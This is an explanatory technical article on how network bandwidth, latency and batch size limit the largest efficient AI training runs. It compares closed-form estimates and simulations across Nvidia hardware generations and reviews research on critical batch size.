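If each GPU performs R MACs per second for a duration T, the cluster can do GPUs × R × T in total. Training takes 3 MACs per parameter and token, or 60N² with 20N tokens. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the largest model that can be trained efficiently:

N = (B / L) × (R × T) / (240 × d'² × b').

The size of the run is again 120N² FLOP, so

C = (1/480) × [(B × R × T) / (L × d'² × b')]².

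The network determines d'. For each micro-batch, a GPU performs two multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, a total of 6 × d'² × b' MACs. It also takes part in four all-reduces and receives about 2 × d' × b' numbers in each. If W_net is the amount of numbers it can receive per second, arithmetic and communication take equally long when

d' = (4 × R) / (3 × W_net).

Memory determines b'. A GPU has to add the gradients from each micro-batch to the sum from earlier ones. That takes d'² × b' MACs, and the GPU has to read and write d'² numbers. With W_mem as the memory bandwidth in one direction, the balance is at

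b' = R / W_mem.

The paper treats the DGX H100, Nvidia's node of eight H100s, as a single large GPU because the links between nodes are the tightest constraint. At 16-bit precision, the node can perform 3.96e15 MACs per second, receive 2.0e11 numbers per second from the network, and read 6.7e12 numbers per second from memory. This gives a d' of 26,400 and a b' of 591. The value of b' is about twice the 298 tokens mentioned above because the gradients have to travel in both directions.

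With a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and three months, the largest model has about 12.6 trillion parameters. Training it takes 1.9e28 FLOP, which the paper rounds to 2e28. The cluster would have 34 copies of the model, each split into 100 stages, and 91 nodes would share each matrix. That makes about 307,000 nodes, or 2.5 million H100s. If d_ff is four times d_model, as the paper assumes, each token would be represented by a list of about 126,000 numbers, more than eight times as many as in Falcon.

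Each gradient step in such a run takes about 0.125 seconds. The balance between arithmetic and traffic leaves out the gradient exchange between the 34 copies. This has little effect on the result, because the exchange would take about 14 milliseconds, or 11% of the step, by the formula for data parallelism.

Errors in the bandwidth figures have a much larger effect because the limit falls with the fourth power of d'. If the network delivered half its nominal bandwidth, d' would double and the limit would drop to about 1.2e27 FLOP. The formula also assumes that nearly all data movement overlaps with arithmetic, which makes the result optimistic.

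### Why the H100's limit is below the A100's

The same calculation for three generations of Nvidia nodes, each with eight GPUs, gives the following limits.

| | DGX-1 (V100) | DGX A100 | DGX H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACs per second | 5.0e14 | 1.25e15 | 3.96e15 |
| Numbers received from the network per second | 2.5e10 | 1.0e11 | 2.0e11 |
| Numbers read from memory per second | 1.8e12 | 3.1e12 | 6.7e12 |
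| Smallest weight block, d' | 26,700 | 16,700 | 26,400 |
| Smallest number of tokens, b' | 278 | 401 | 591 |
| Largest model | 3.3 trillion parameters | 15 trillion parameters | 12.6 trillion parameters |
| Efficiency limit | 1e27 FLOP | 3e28 FLOP | 2e28 FLOP |

From the A100 to the H100, arithmetic became 3.2 times faster, but network bandwidth only doubled and memory bandwidth grew 2.2-fold. The newer chip therefore needs larger pieces to stay busy. Inserting the expressions for d' and b' into the formula shows how strong this effect is:

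C is proportional to W_net⁴ × W_mem² / R⁴.

Faster arithmetic on its own lowers the limit. Doubling R without increasing bandwidth would reduce it to a sixteenth of its value. With the V100's successor, the limit rose about 20-fold because network bandwidth quadrupled while arithmetic became only 2.5 times faster.

The H100 has a slightly lower limit than the A100, but it is faster in every row of the table, so a cluster of H100s would finish any of these runs sooner than a cluster of as many A100s. The limit is the point at which a chip starts to fall short of its own peak speed, and the H100's peak is higher. A run at the A100's limit would need about 10 million GPUs, four times as many as a run at the H100's limit.

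Measurements on much smaller clusters show the same trend. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) examined a form of data parallelism in which each GPU stores only part of the model and fetches the rest when needed. As clusters grew, communication took up a larger share of the time, and the problem was worse on newer hardware. At large scale, model parallelism (dividing the model itself among GPUs) became a viable alternative, contrary to the usual recommendations. The experiments support the direction of the formula but can't confirm a limit at 2e28 FLOP.

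More network bandwidth could raise the limit a great deal. Nvidia's SuperPOD connects H100 nodes with links 4.5 times as fast, which reduces d' to 5,900. At that size, the weights and their gradients fit into the small, fast memory on the processor chip, so the GPU no longer fetches them from main memory for every micro-batch. The paper then sets b' to 16, close to the minimum that the chip's matrix circuits can use. Bandwidth alone would allow a run of 1e34 FLOP.

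Such a run would far exceed the latency limit, so latency becomes the constraint instead. The calculation also assumes fast links throughout the network, but a run of 1e30 FLOP or more would have to spread each matrix over thousands of nodes, while the superpods in the paper's example have 32 nodes each.

### The efficiency limit set by latency

Even with unlimited bandwidth, a piece can be too small to process efficiently. Each multiplication still takes at least the time t of 9 microseconds assumed for the latency limit. A GPU stays busy only if the arithmetic takes at least that long, so d'² × b' / R can't be smaller than t. Inserting this into the formula for the size of the run gives

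C ≤ (1/480) × [(B × T) / (L × t)]².

For a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and three months, the result is 2.6e30 FLOP, which the paper rounds to 3e30. In the DGX H100 example, a multiplication takes about 104 microseconds, nearly 12 times the minimum, so latency doesn't yet affect utilization at 2e28 FLOP.

The result is exactly one ninth of the paper's latency limit, because keeping the GPUs busy makes each step longer. A step is fastest when the batch passes through the layers without a long queue of micro-batches. It then contains 4L multiplications in sequence, but most GPUs are idle most of the time. Keeping them busy requires a pipeline with 2L micro-batches. Each GPU performs six multiplications per micro-batch, for a total of 12L in sequence. A step therefore takes at least three times as long, and the largest model has a third of the parameters. Compute grows with the square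 of the number of parameters, so the largest run uses one ninth of the compute.

A developer could still finish a run of between 3e30 and 2e31 FLOP in three months, but only by giving up the efficient schedule. Faster networks would not help unless they also reduced latency.

### What happens beyond the limits

Utilization falls gradually when bandwidth is the constraint. For a fixed model and batch on n GPUs, with the best combination of data, tensor and pipeline parallelism, total traffic grows as n^(1/4) and the cluster's total bandwidth grows as n. Communication time therefore falls as 1/n^(3/4), and utilization falls as 1/n^(1/4).

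With 16 times as many GPUs, each works half as efficiently, and the run finishes eight times sooner. If the pipeline can't get any longer because every layer already has its own stage, utilization falls faster, as 1/n^(1/3). Making the run ten times faster then takes about 32 times as many GPUs, instead of 22.

When latency is the constraint, utilization falls as 1/n, because additional GPUs don't shorten the step at all.

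## Simulations of whole training runs, and how newer hardware changes the result

The formulas for the efficiency and latency limits deal with one constraint at a time, but in a real gradient step a GPU loses time to its memory, the network and fixed delays. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore wrote a simulator that adds up these losses over a whole training run. The user enters the size of the run in FLOP, the time available, the specifications of a GPU and a description of the network, and the program looks for the smallest cluster that can finish in time.

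### How the simulator works

The simulator starts with a single matrix multiplication on one GPU. The numbers travel from main memory through two smaller and faster memories to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The simulator calculates how long the data movement takes at each level and how long the arithmetic takes. A GPU can do all of this at once, so the simulator takes the longest of these times and adds a fixed delay for starting and finishing. GPUs slow down as they heat up, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured the clock speeds they can sustain and used those instead of the datasheet values.

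In the standard setup, the network has two levels, one within nodes of eight GPUs and one between nodes, each with its own bandwidth and latency. An all-reduce runs first within the nodes and then between them, so that only partial totals cross the slower links. Leaving out some special cases, a gradient step takes

latency + gradient exchange + max(arithmetic, other traffic) / (1 − idle share).

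The simulator doesn't let the gradient exchange between copies of the model overlap with arithmetic, so the exchange is a separate term. Other traffic can overlap with arithmetic, so only the longer of those two times counts. The idle share comes from the pipeline, and it is zero under the Zero Bubble schedule if there are enough micro-batches.

For a given number of GPUs, the program tries every way of dividing the work among data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, and every way of assigning these to the levels of the network. It keeps the fastest layout and repeats the search with other numbers of GPUs until it finds the smallest cluster that meets the deadline.

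The best layout depends on the bottleneck. When memory bandwidth is scarce, tensor parallelism has an advantage because it can split the matrices in two directions. When network bandwidth is scarce, pipelines work best at small scale and tensor parallelism at large scale. When latency is the bottleneck, data parallelism is best because it incurs the network delay only twice per batch, while the other methods incur it at every layer or pipeline stage.

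Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated increasingly large three-month runs and recorded the size at which utilization fell below 80%, the threshold that defines the efficiency limit. This threshold is a convention, and a run slightly above the limit is only slightly less efficient than one just below it.

### Scaling rules and results

A larger run trains a larger model, so the program also needs rules for the model's shape. In the baseline scenario, they are:

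- batch size = 4.2 million tokens × √E × (C / 3e23)^(1/6)
- number of layers = 0.10 × (d_model × d_ff)^0.375
- experts per layer, E = 8 × √(d_model × d_ff / (4 × 12,288²))
- inner width, d_ff = 4 × d_model
- training tokens = 20 × N

C is the size of the run in FLOP, and E is 1 for a dense model. The starting values come from existing models, such as GPT-3's batch size and the eight experts attributed to GPT-4. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph concede there is little solid evidence for the rules.

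For a dense run of 2e28 FLOP, the simulation's rules give a batch of about 27 million tokens and a model with about 590 layers. The closed form assumes 4 million tokens and 100 layers, but the limit depends only on the ratio of batch size to layers. That ratio is about 45,000 tokens per layer in the simulation and 40,000 in the closed form, so the two methods give similar limits.

| GPU | Closed form, dense (FLOP) | Simulation, dense (FLOP) | Simulation, sparse (FLOP) |
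|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1e27 | 3e27 | 2e27 |
| A100 | 3e28 | 3e28 | 2e29 |
| H100 | 2e28 | 2e28 | 7e28 |

The agreement means the algebra didn't leave out anything important that the simulator contains. It is not evidence that the inputs are right, because both methods use the same ones. The depth rule in particular is doubtful. For a model of this size, the curve fitted to the models of Hoffmann and colleagues gives about 300 layers, half as many as the simulator uses. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph attribute the discrepancy to the attention layers, which their simplified model leaves out. According to the closed-form formula, halving the depth would roughly quadruple the limit.

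The higher limits for sparse models on the A100 and H100 also depend on the rules. In the closed form, a sparsity factor of E divides the limit by E, but a batch size that grows with √E multiplies it by E, so sparsity has no net effect. Much of the simulated advantage probably comes from depth, which the simulator derives from the size of a single expert. At 7e28 FLOP, the rules give a sparse model with 24 experts about 450 layers and a dense model about 700. This difference would raise the limit about 2.4-fold, compared with the simulated gain of 3.5-fold on the H100.

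Epoch AI published an interactive version of the simulator in November 2024 and demonstrated it with the GTX 580, the GPU that AlexNet's developers used in 2012. A three-month run on these chips could have reached 1e26 FLOP, twice the size of the largest run known in 2024, before utilization fell below 80%. It would have taken 16 million GPUs, at a cost of about $5 billion, with 1,024 copies of the model, 32 pipeline stages and 512-way tensor parallelism. Such an old chip does surprisingly well because its arithmetic is slow relative to its external network. It performs only about a third as many operations as an H100 for each number the network can carry.

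### What the simulator leaves out

Most of the omissions make the simulated limits too high. For example, the simulated GPUs never fail. In a real run with millions of GPUs, failures would be constant, and the working GPUs would have to wait or repeat work. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect this to be difficult but probably manageable.

The simulator also leaves out most of the network's layout. It assumes that every GPU gets the full bandwidth of its level, whichever GPUs it exchanges data with, and that links are never congested. Real networks often have less bandwidth over long distances. In the closed form, the efficiency limit depends on the fourth power of network bandwidth, so a 20% loss of bandwidth would lower the limit by about 60%.

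Attention lowers the true limit by adding both arithmetic and data movement. In a dense model at the 2e28 FLOP limit, attention over 8,192 tokens would add about 4% to the arithmetic, but over 100,000 tokens it could add almost 50%. The extra data movement occurs when a micro-batch is shorter than the text it comes from, because the GPUs then need data about earlier tokens from outside the micro-batch.

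For sparse models, the simulator assumes that each token goes to one expert and that all experts receive the same number of tokens. In practice, some experts receive more tokens than others, and the GPUs with fewer tokens have to wait for the GPUs with more. Many sparse models also send each token to several experts and add up the results, which takes more communication. The sparse limits are therefore more optimistic than the dense ones.

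The simulator also makes a pessimistic assumption, that GPUs do all the additions in an all-reduce. Network switches can do some of them as the data passes through, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph mention in a footnote can halve the data that each GPU has to receive. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists a version of this technique, called SHARP, among the features of its InfiniBand networks. Halving the traffic has the same effect in the closed form as doubling network bandwidth, so it could raise the H100's limit up to 16-fold, to about 3e29 FLOP. This could outweigh several of the optimistic assumptions.

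### Faster networks and shorter delays

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated H100s with better networks and shorter delays than any that exist. In the "NVLink everywhere" case, any number of GPUs can exchange data at the speed now possible only within a node.

| H100 cluster | Dense models (FLOP) | Sparse models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2e28 | 7e28 |
| All latencies divided by ten | 1e29 | 7e28 |
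| NVLink everywhere | 4e29 | 7e29 |
| NVLink everywhere, latencies divided by ten | 5e31 | 1e32 |
| Unlimited network bandwidth, latencies divided by ten | 9e31 | 6e32 |

For dense models, shorter delays alone raise the limit fivefold, and a faster network alone raises it 20-fold. Together they raise it 2,500-fold, compared with the 100-fold increase they would produce if the two gains were independent.

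Faster networks and shorter delays each remove only one of the two obstacles to splitting the work into smaller pieces. A faster network lets developers spread a matrix over more GPUs without leaving the GPUs waiting for data. But each GPU then needs less time for its piece, so the fixed delay takes up a larger share of that time. Shorter delays alone have little effect because the slow network still requires large pieces. Once both have improved, even unlimited bandwidth less than doubles the limit for dense models, and latency becomes the main constraint.

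Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think latency can perhaps be cut tenfold at most without a fundamentally different technology. In their summary, they say better interconnects could bring a gain of at most two orders of magnitude, although the simulation with both improvements gives more than three. The lower figure matches the hundredfold gain in their formula for latency alone.

The upper rows of the table matter more in practice, because a run of 1e30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices of about $3.50 per H100 per hour.

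### Racks of 72 GPUs

Since 2024, hardware has moved some way towards NVLink everywhere. The GB200 NVL72 rack uses NVLink to connect 72 Blackwell GPUs, the successors to the H100. Nvidia describes them as acting like one massive GPU. The closed form can also treat them as a single device, as it did the eight GPUs of a DGX H100. Calculating the efficiency limit at 16-bit precision takes five steps, with the same batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and three months as before.

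1. **Arithmetic.** Nvidia's datasheet gives 3.6e17 FLOP per second for the rack. This figure applies to matrices with many zeros that the chip can skip, which ordinary training doesn't use. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, lists 2.5e15 FLOP per second per GPU for ordinary matrices. For 72 GPUs, that makes 1.8e17 FLOP, or R = 9.0e16 MACs per second.
2. **Outside network.** Nvidia's *DGX GB200* specifications list 72 ports of 400 gigabits per second, one per GPU. Together they receive 3.6e12 bytes per second, so W_net = 1.8e12 numbers at two bytes each.
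3. **Memory.** The rack's memory bandwidth is 5.76e14 bytes per second for reading and writing together. Half of that gives W_mem = 1.44e14 numbers per second in one direction.
4. **Smallest efficient pieces.** The smallest weight block has sides of d' = 4 × 9.0e16 / (3 × 1.8e12) = 66,700. The smallest number of tokens is b' = 9.0e16 / 1.44e14 = 625.
5. **Largest run.** The largest model has N = (4e6 / 100) × (9.0e16 × 7.9e6) / (240 × 66,700² × 625) = 4.3e13 parameters. Training it takes 120N² = 2.2e29 FLOP.

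The limit is therefore about 11 times as high as for the DGX H100. A run of this size would train a model with 43 trillion parameters on about 153,000 racks, or 11 million GPUs. It would use 32 copies of the model, each with 100 pipeline stages, and 48 racks would share each matrix.

All of the gain comes from the size of the rack. A Blackwell GPU does 2.5 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100 but has the same 400 gigabits per second of network bandwidth outside its node. In nodes of eight, these GPUs would reach their limit at about 3e27 FLOP, a seventh of the H100's limit. A group of 72 has nine times the arithmetic rate, network bandwidth and memory bandwidth of a group of eight. Since C ∝ W_net⁴ × W_mem² / R⁴, this raises the limit by a factor of 81.

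Treating the rack as one device makes sense only if the links inside it are fast enough. If the 72 GPUs divide the rack's block evenly, each gets a piece with sides of about 7,900. At NVLink's speed of 0.9 terabytes per second in each direction, sides of 3,700 would be enough to keep the GPUs busy, so these links are not the bottleneck.

The gradient exchange is a greater problem. The 32 copies need 9.6 milliseconds to exchange their gradients, while the rest of the step takes 37 milliseconds. The two can't overlap, because the network is fully occupied during the arithmetic. The exchange alone reduces utilization to 79%, compared with 90% in the same calculation for H100s. By the 80% criterion, the limit for GB200 racks is therefore slightly below 2.2e29 FLOP, even if nothing else lowers utilization.

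Newer racks have much faster outside networks. The GB300 has the same 16-bit arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as the GB200, according to Nvidia, but its DGX version has twice the outside network bandwidth, at 800 gigabits per second per GPU. Its successor, Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production. Nvidia gives its outside network bandwidth as 32.4 terabytes per second, counting both directions, which is more than four times that of the GB200.

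| | DGX H100 | GB200 rack | GB300 rack | Vera Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| MACs per second | 4.0e15 | 9.0e16 | 9.0e16 | 1.4e17 |
| Numbers received from outside per second | 2.0e11 | 1.8e12 | 3.6e12 | 8.1e12 |
| Numbers read from memory per second | 6.7e12 | 1.4e14 | 1.4e14 | 3.5e14 |
| Smallest weight block, d' | 26,400 | 66,700 | 33,300 | 23,700 |
| Smallest number of tokens, b' | 591 | 625 | 625 | 411 |
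| Time for one such multiplication | 104 microseconds | 31 microseconds | 7.7 microseconds | 1.6 microseconds |
| Efficiency limit from bandwidth | 1.9e28 FLOP | 2.2e29 FLOP | 3.5e30 FLOP | 8e31 FLOP |
| Efficiency limit from latency | 2.6e30 FLOP | 2.6e30 FLOP | 2.6e30 FLOP | 2.6e30 FLOP |

The limit for each system is the lower of the last two rows. Bandwidth still limits GB200 racks, but latency limits GB300 and Vera Rubin racks, whose smallest efficient multiplications would take less than the 9 microseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume as a minimum. Under these assumptions, the limit for both is 2.6e30 FLOP, and more bandwidth would not raise it.

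The Vera Rubin figure of 8e31 FLOP is too high, because the links inside the rack would become the bottleneck at about 3e31 FLOP. The limit is lower still at 8-bit precision, which many developers now use for much of their training. From the GB200 to Vera Rubin, arithmetic became 3.5 times faster at 8 bits but only 1.6 times faster at 16 bits. At 8 bits, the outside network and memory of a Vera Rubin rack would set a limit of about 1.4e31 FLOP. The published memory bandwidth has also changed, from about 22 terabytes per second per GPU in StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* to 19.2 in Nvidia's current specifications. None of these corrections brings the bandwidth limit below the latency limit.

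### Has latency improved?

The evidence on latency is thin and mixed. In *Inter-GPU Latency on B200 Higher Than on Hopper*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, a user compares eight-GPU servers by timing an all-reduce of 8 bytes, a message so short that latency accounts for nearly all of the time. The best result was about 3 microseconds on B200s, which belong to the Blackwell generation, and about 2.3 microseconds on H800s and H200s, two variants of the H100. The newer chip was therefore about 30% slower with the same tuning. This is one user's measurement, and the software or the server may explain the difference.

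Software has improved more clearly. Nvidia claims that new routines in its NCCL software reduce the latency of small messages by up to a factor of nine. The routines work only among GPUs that NVLink connects directly, up to 72 in a GB200 or GB300 rack. In servers with eight GPUs, the company reports up to 2.5 times higher performance for small and medium-sized messages. These are the manufacturer's best cases, but the forum measurements also suggest that latency is lower than the roughly 10 microseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph quote for an all-reduce within a node, a value they took from a 2018 Nvidia presentation.

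The measurements are also lower than the 4.5 microseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allowed for the network, out of a total of 9 microseconds. Replacing this allowance with 3 microseconds reduces the total to 7.5 and raises the latency-imposed efficiency limit to about 3.7e30 FLOP. The other 4.5 microseconds, for the multiplication itself, may also differ on GPUs newer than the A100.

At these sizes, though, most of the delay would arise between racks. If 48 GB200 racks share each matrix in a grid of roughly seven by seven, each all-reduce involves about seven racks. Epoch AI's 2030 study gives a formula for the tree that NCCL builds between nodes, and it puts the latency at about 46 microseconds per multiplication, longer than the 31 microseconds of arithmetic. Latency would then be the tighter constraint for GB200 racks as well, lowering their limit from 2.2e29 to about 1e29 FLOP.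 For H100s, the same formula gives about 43 microseconds, well below their 104 microseconds of arithmetic, so their limit stays at 2e28 FLOP. The newer racks would therefore raise the limit by a factor of five instead of 11.

The simulator is more lenient here because, under the Zero Bubble schedule, it lets a GPU work on other micro-batches while it waits for the network. The only delays left are those of the gradient exchange and the multiplications themselves. How much of the waiting developers could hide on a cluster of thousands of racks is an engineering question, and measuring small all-reduces between racks would be a first step towards answering it.

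## Experiments on how large a batch can usefully be

Developers can also raise both limits without new hardware by increasing the batch size, because both limits grow with its square. But a larger batch helps only if the run then needs correspondingly fewer gradient steps, and no published experiment has tested this anywhere near 1e28 FLOP. The evidence consists of a theory from 2018 and several experiments on much smaller models.

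### Why large batches stop helping

The gradient from one batch, a random sample of text, is an estimate of the true gradient, which is the average over all the text the model could train on. In a small batch, chance differences between texts can outweigh what they have in common, so a single update may improve the model little. Doubling the batch halves the variance of the estimate. Once the estimate is close to the true gradient, more tokens hardly change it, and processing them wastes computation.

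McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put this into a formula. They approximated the loss around the current parameters by a quadratic function and calculated how much a single step of the best possible length reduces it:

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B).

Here B is the batch size, ΔL_max is the reduction that the exact gradient would give, and B_noise is the gradient noise scale. A batch one tenth the size of the noise scale achieves 9% of the maximum reduction, one equal to the noise scale achieves 50%, and one ten times as large achieves 91%. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step when the batch is well below the noise scale, but adds almost nothing when it is well above.

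In its simplest form, the noise scale is

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|².

The numerator is the variance of the gradient across individual examples, summed over all parameters. The denominator is the squared length of the true gradient. The full version also accounts for the curvature of the loss.

This ratio explains why better models can use larger batches. As the loss falls, the true gradient gets shorter, while the gradients from different texts still differ about as much as before. For example, if a model has a single parameter x and its loss exceeds the minimum by ½hx², the gradient is hx, and its square is 2h times the excess loss. If the variance stays the same, halving the excess loss doubles the noise scale.

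Averaged over a whole run, the formula becomes a trade-off between steps and data:

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1.

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as E_min / S_min, where E_min is the smallest number of tokens a run can process to reach a given loss, and S_min is the smallest number of steps it can take to reach that loss. Both are minimums across all batch sizes.

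| Batch size relative to the critical size | Steps relative to the minimum | Tokens relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

To test the theory, they trained models on tasks ranging from digit recognition to the computer game Dota 2. They tried many batch sizes and tuned the learning rate (the length of the steps) separately for each size. The critical batch ranged from 20 images for a small image-compression model to at least 10 million observations for Dota, and the noise scale predicted it to within about an order of magnitude. The critical batch typically grew tenfold or more during a run. The only language models were one-layer LSTMs, a type of network that the Transformer has since replaced. Larger LSTMs had about the same noise scale as smaller ones at the same loss, but they reached a lower loss and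 therefore a larger noise scale.

### From loss to compute

To estimate how the critical batch size grows with compute, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined this theory with the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Their argument starts from the reducible loss, the part of the loss that a better model could still remove. The rest comes from the unpredictability of the text. The closer a model's predictions are to the real distribution of text, the more samples it takes to detect any difference between the two. Computing a useful gradient requires at least detecting this difference, so they expect the noise scale to be inversely proportional to the reducible loss.

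For compute-optimal dense models, the reducible loss falls roughly as C^(−1/6). The critical batch should therefore grow as C^(1/6), or as the cube root of the number of parameters. A million times more compute allows a batch ten times as large. The simulator starts from 4.2 million tokens at 3e23 FLOP, so a run of 1e28 FLOP gets a batch of

4.2 million × (1e28 / 3e23)^(1/6) = 24 million tokens.

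This derivation relies on the assumptions that the critical batch follows the noise scale, that the noise scale depends only on the reducible loss, and that the scaling law holds far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe the dependence on reducible loss as a conjecture.

### Measuring the critical batch with full training runs

A more direct method is to train the same model with different batch sizes and count the steps. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, did this for five Transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter with a batch of 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens, and recorded the final loss. Then they measured how many steps each model needed to reach that loss with batches of 64 to 16,384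 sequences.

Doubling the batch halved the number of steps until the batch reached about 1,000 sequences, or nearly 2,000 for the largest three models. Beyond that, the saving shrank. Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch as the largest one that needs at most 20% more steps, and therefore 20% more tokens, than perfect scaling would require. They found that it grows as N^0.47 for compute-optimal runs.

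In these runs, larger models also trained on more data, so the growth in the critical batch could have come from either. Two further experiments separated the two effects. When the data was held at about 3 billion tokens, the critical batch grew with model size N only as N^0.087, so a model eight times as large could use a batch 1.2 times as large. When the model was held at 302 million parameters and the data varied from 0.28 to 4 times the compute-optimal amount, the critical batch grew about as fast as it had when both increased. The amount of data therefore accounts for nearly all of the growth.

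In theory, model size should matter this little. With suitable initial values, very wide networks of different widths follow almost the same path in training, so they should respond to batch size in the same way. To study the dependence on data, Zhang and colleagues analysed a simple regression problem and found that the critical batch can grow as a power of the amount of data. The exponent depends on the structure of the problem and can be zero, so the theory doesn't predict 0.47 for language.

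The units need some care. The original fit counts the batch in sequences of 512 tokens and the parameters in millions. Epoch AI gives the law entirely in tokens, with D for the training data:

B = 17.75 × D^0.47.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the law to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 to 152 billion tokens, but with a coefficient of 22.91. The two versions agree if the second counts the batch in 512-token sequences and the data in millions of tokens, since 22.91 × 512 / (10^6)^0.47 = 17.75. For the 151-million-parameter model, the token version gives a batch of about 510,000 tokens, close to the 504,000 from the fit to model size.

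A compute-optimal run of 1e28 FLOP would train on about 183 trillion tokens. For that run, the law gives a critical batch of 90 million tokens, nearly four times the 24 million from the theory based on loss. The two estimates already differ at 3e23 FLOP, where the law gives 7.7 million tokens and the theory gives 4.2 million.

### Critical and optimal batch size

The 20% threshold is much stricter than the definition used by McCandlish and colleagues, whose critical batch size is the one at which a run processes twice the minimum number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve, so their critical batch size can be calculated as one fifth of the older one, plus 1.2 times the optimal batch size. For the 151-million-parameter model, the critical batch size is about 500,000 tokens by the stricter definition and 1.7 million by the older one.

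The optimal batch size is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed model and a fixed amount of data, regardless of how long the run takes. The critical batch size is larger by definition, because it allows some waste in exchange for fewer steps.

This distinction affects the most optimistic estimate of the limits. In 2024, Bi and colleagues at DeepSeek reported that batch size grows as C^0.33. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat this as a law for the critical batch. But according to Zhang and colleagues, the DeepSeek study looked for the optimal batch at a given compute budget and didn't separate the effects of model size and data. Starting from the same 4.2 million tokens at 3e23 FLOP, the DeepSeek exponent gives a batch of about 127 million tokens at 1e28 FLOP.

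The critical batch can't, by definition, be smaller than the optimal batch, so if the optimal batch really grows that fast, the critical batch must eventually grow at least as fast. But under Zhang and colleagues' law, the critical batch grows only as C^0.235 in compute-optimal runs. With the starting values used here, the optimal batch would exceed the critical batch beyond about 2e26 FLOP, so the two laws can't both hold at the scale of the efficiency limit.

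One possible explanation is that DeepSeek trained many of its models on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out. If batch size depends on data, such runs can use larger batches for the same compute. But for D^0.47 to match C^0.33, data would have to grow as C^0.70, rather than as C^0.5, as it does in compute-optimal training. If it did, applying the DeepSeek exponent to compute-optimal runs could greatly overstate the batch they can use.

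### Measuring the critical batch during a run

Full training runs at many batch sizes take a lot of compute. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried a method that needs less, using OLMo, a family of language models with openly available training data. They took checkpoints (saved states of a model) from different points in the training of 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, then continued training from each one for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. When they multiplied the batch size by k, they multiplied the learning rate by √k. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses with smaller batches.

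In both models, the critical batch started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. This supports the finding that model size has little effect on the critical batch. The law of Zhang and colleagues gives a smaller figure, about 6 million tokens, for a run of 600 billion tokens, the training budget of the OLMo study. But that figure is a single batch size for the whole run, while the 16.8 million is the batch that a model tolerates late in training.

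A weakness of the test is that 2 billion tokens make only about 120 steps at 16.8 million tokens per batch. Merrill and colleagues assume that two runs with nearly equal losses after this short stretch will stay close. They chose the tolerance of 0.01 arbitrarily, and they acknowledge that a longer stretch could give a larger critical batch, because the loss needs time to recover from the change.

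A full training run gave some support to the assumption. Merrill and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model with a batch that started small and doubled twice as the critical batch size grew. The run took 43% fewer steps than the original and ended with a slightly lower loss. The saving was smaller than one might expect from a fourfold increase in batch size because the batch reached its full size of 4,096 documents only after about 503 billion tokens. The run is good evidence that the batch can grow during training, but it tested the largest batch only near the end.

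The same study casts doubt on using the noise scale to estimate the critical batch. In both OLMo models, the simple noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch, and in the larger model it also followed a different trend. McCandlish and colleagues had already found that the noise scale underestimated the critical batch in two image-generating models. Their derivation assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in all directions, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step length for each parameter separately.

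The theoretical law for batch growth doesn't depend directly on the measured noise scale, but the law's starting value might. That value, 4.2 million tokens, comes from GPT-3, whose developers used the noise scale to guide their choice of batch size. If the noise scale was a poor guide, they may have chosen a batch well below the critical size. According to the closed form, quadrupling the starting value to 16.8 million tokens without changing the exponent would raise the efficiency limit about 20-fold.

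### What each rule does to the limits

The table compares four rules for batch size in three-month runs of dense models on H100s. The first assumes that the batch stays at the 16.8 million tokens measured in OLMo, however large the run.

| Rule for batch size | Growth with compute | Batch at 1e28 FLOP | Time per step at 1e28 FLOP | Efficiency limit | Latency limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from Merrill and colleagues | none | 17 million tokens | 0.7 seconds | 2e28 FLOP | 5e30 FLOP |
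| Inverse of reducible loss, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | C^0.17 | 24 million tokens | 1.0 second | 2e28 FLOP | 7e31 FLOP |
| Growth with data, Zhang and colleagues | C^0.235 | 90 million tokens | 3.9 seconds | 3e30 FLOP | 1e34 FLOP |
| DeepSeek's exponent | C^0.33 | 127 million tokens | 5.5 seconds | 3e33 FLOP | 3e36 FLOP |

The efficiency limits in the last three rows come from the simulator. The closed-form equations give those in the first row and the latency limit for the law of Zhang and colleagues, with depth growing as N^0.27 from 100 layers at 3e23 FLOP.

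At 1e28 FLOP, the batch sizes in the second and fourth rows differ by a factor of five, but the efficiency limits differ by more than five orders of magnitude. Much of the difference in limits comes from the feedback between batch size and run size. The DeepSeek exponent raises the limit by about three orders of magnitude in the closed form and by 5.2 orders of magnitude in the simulation.

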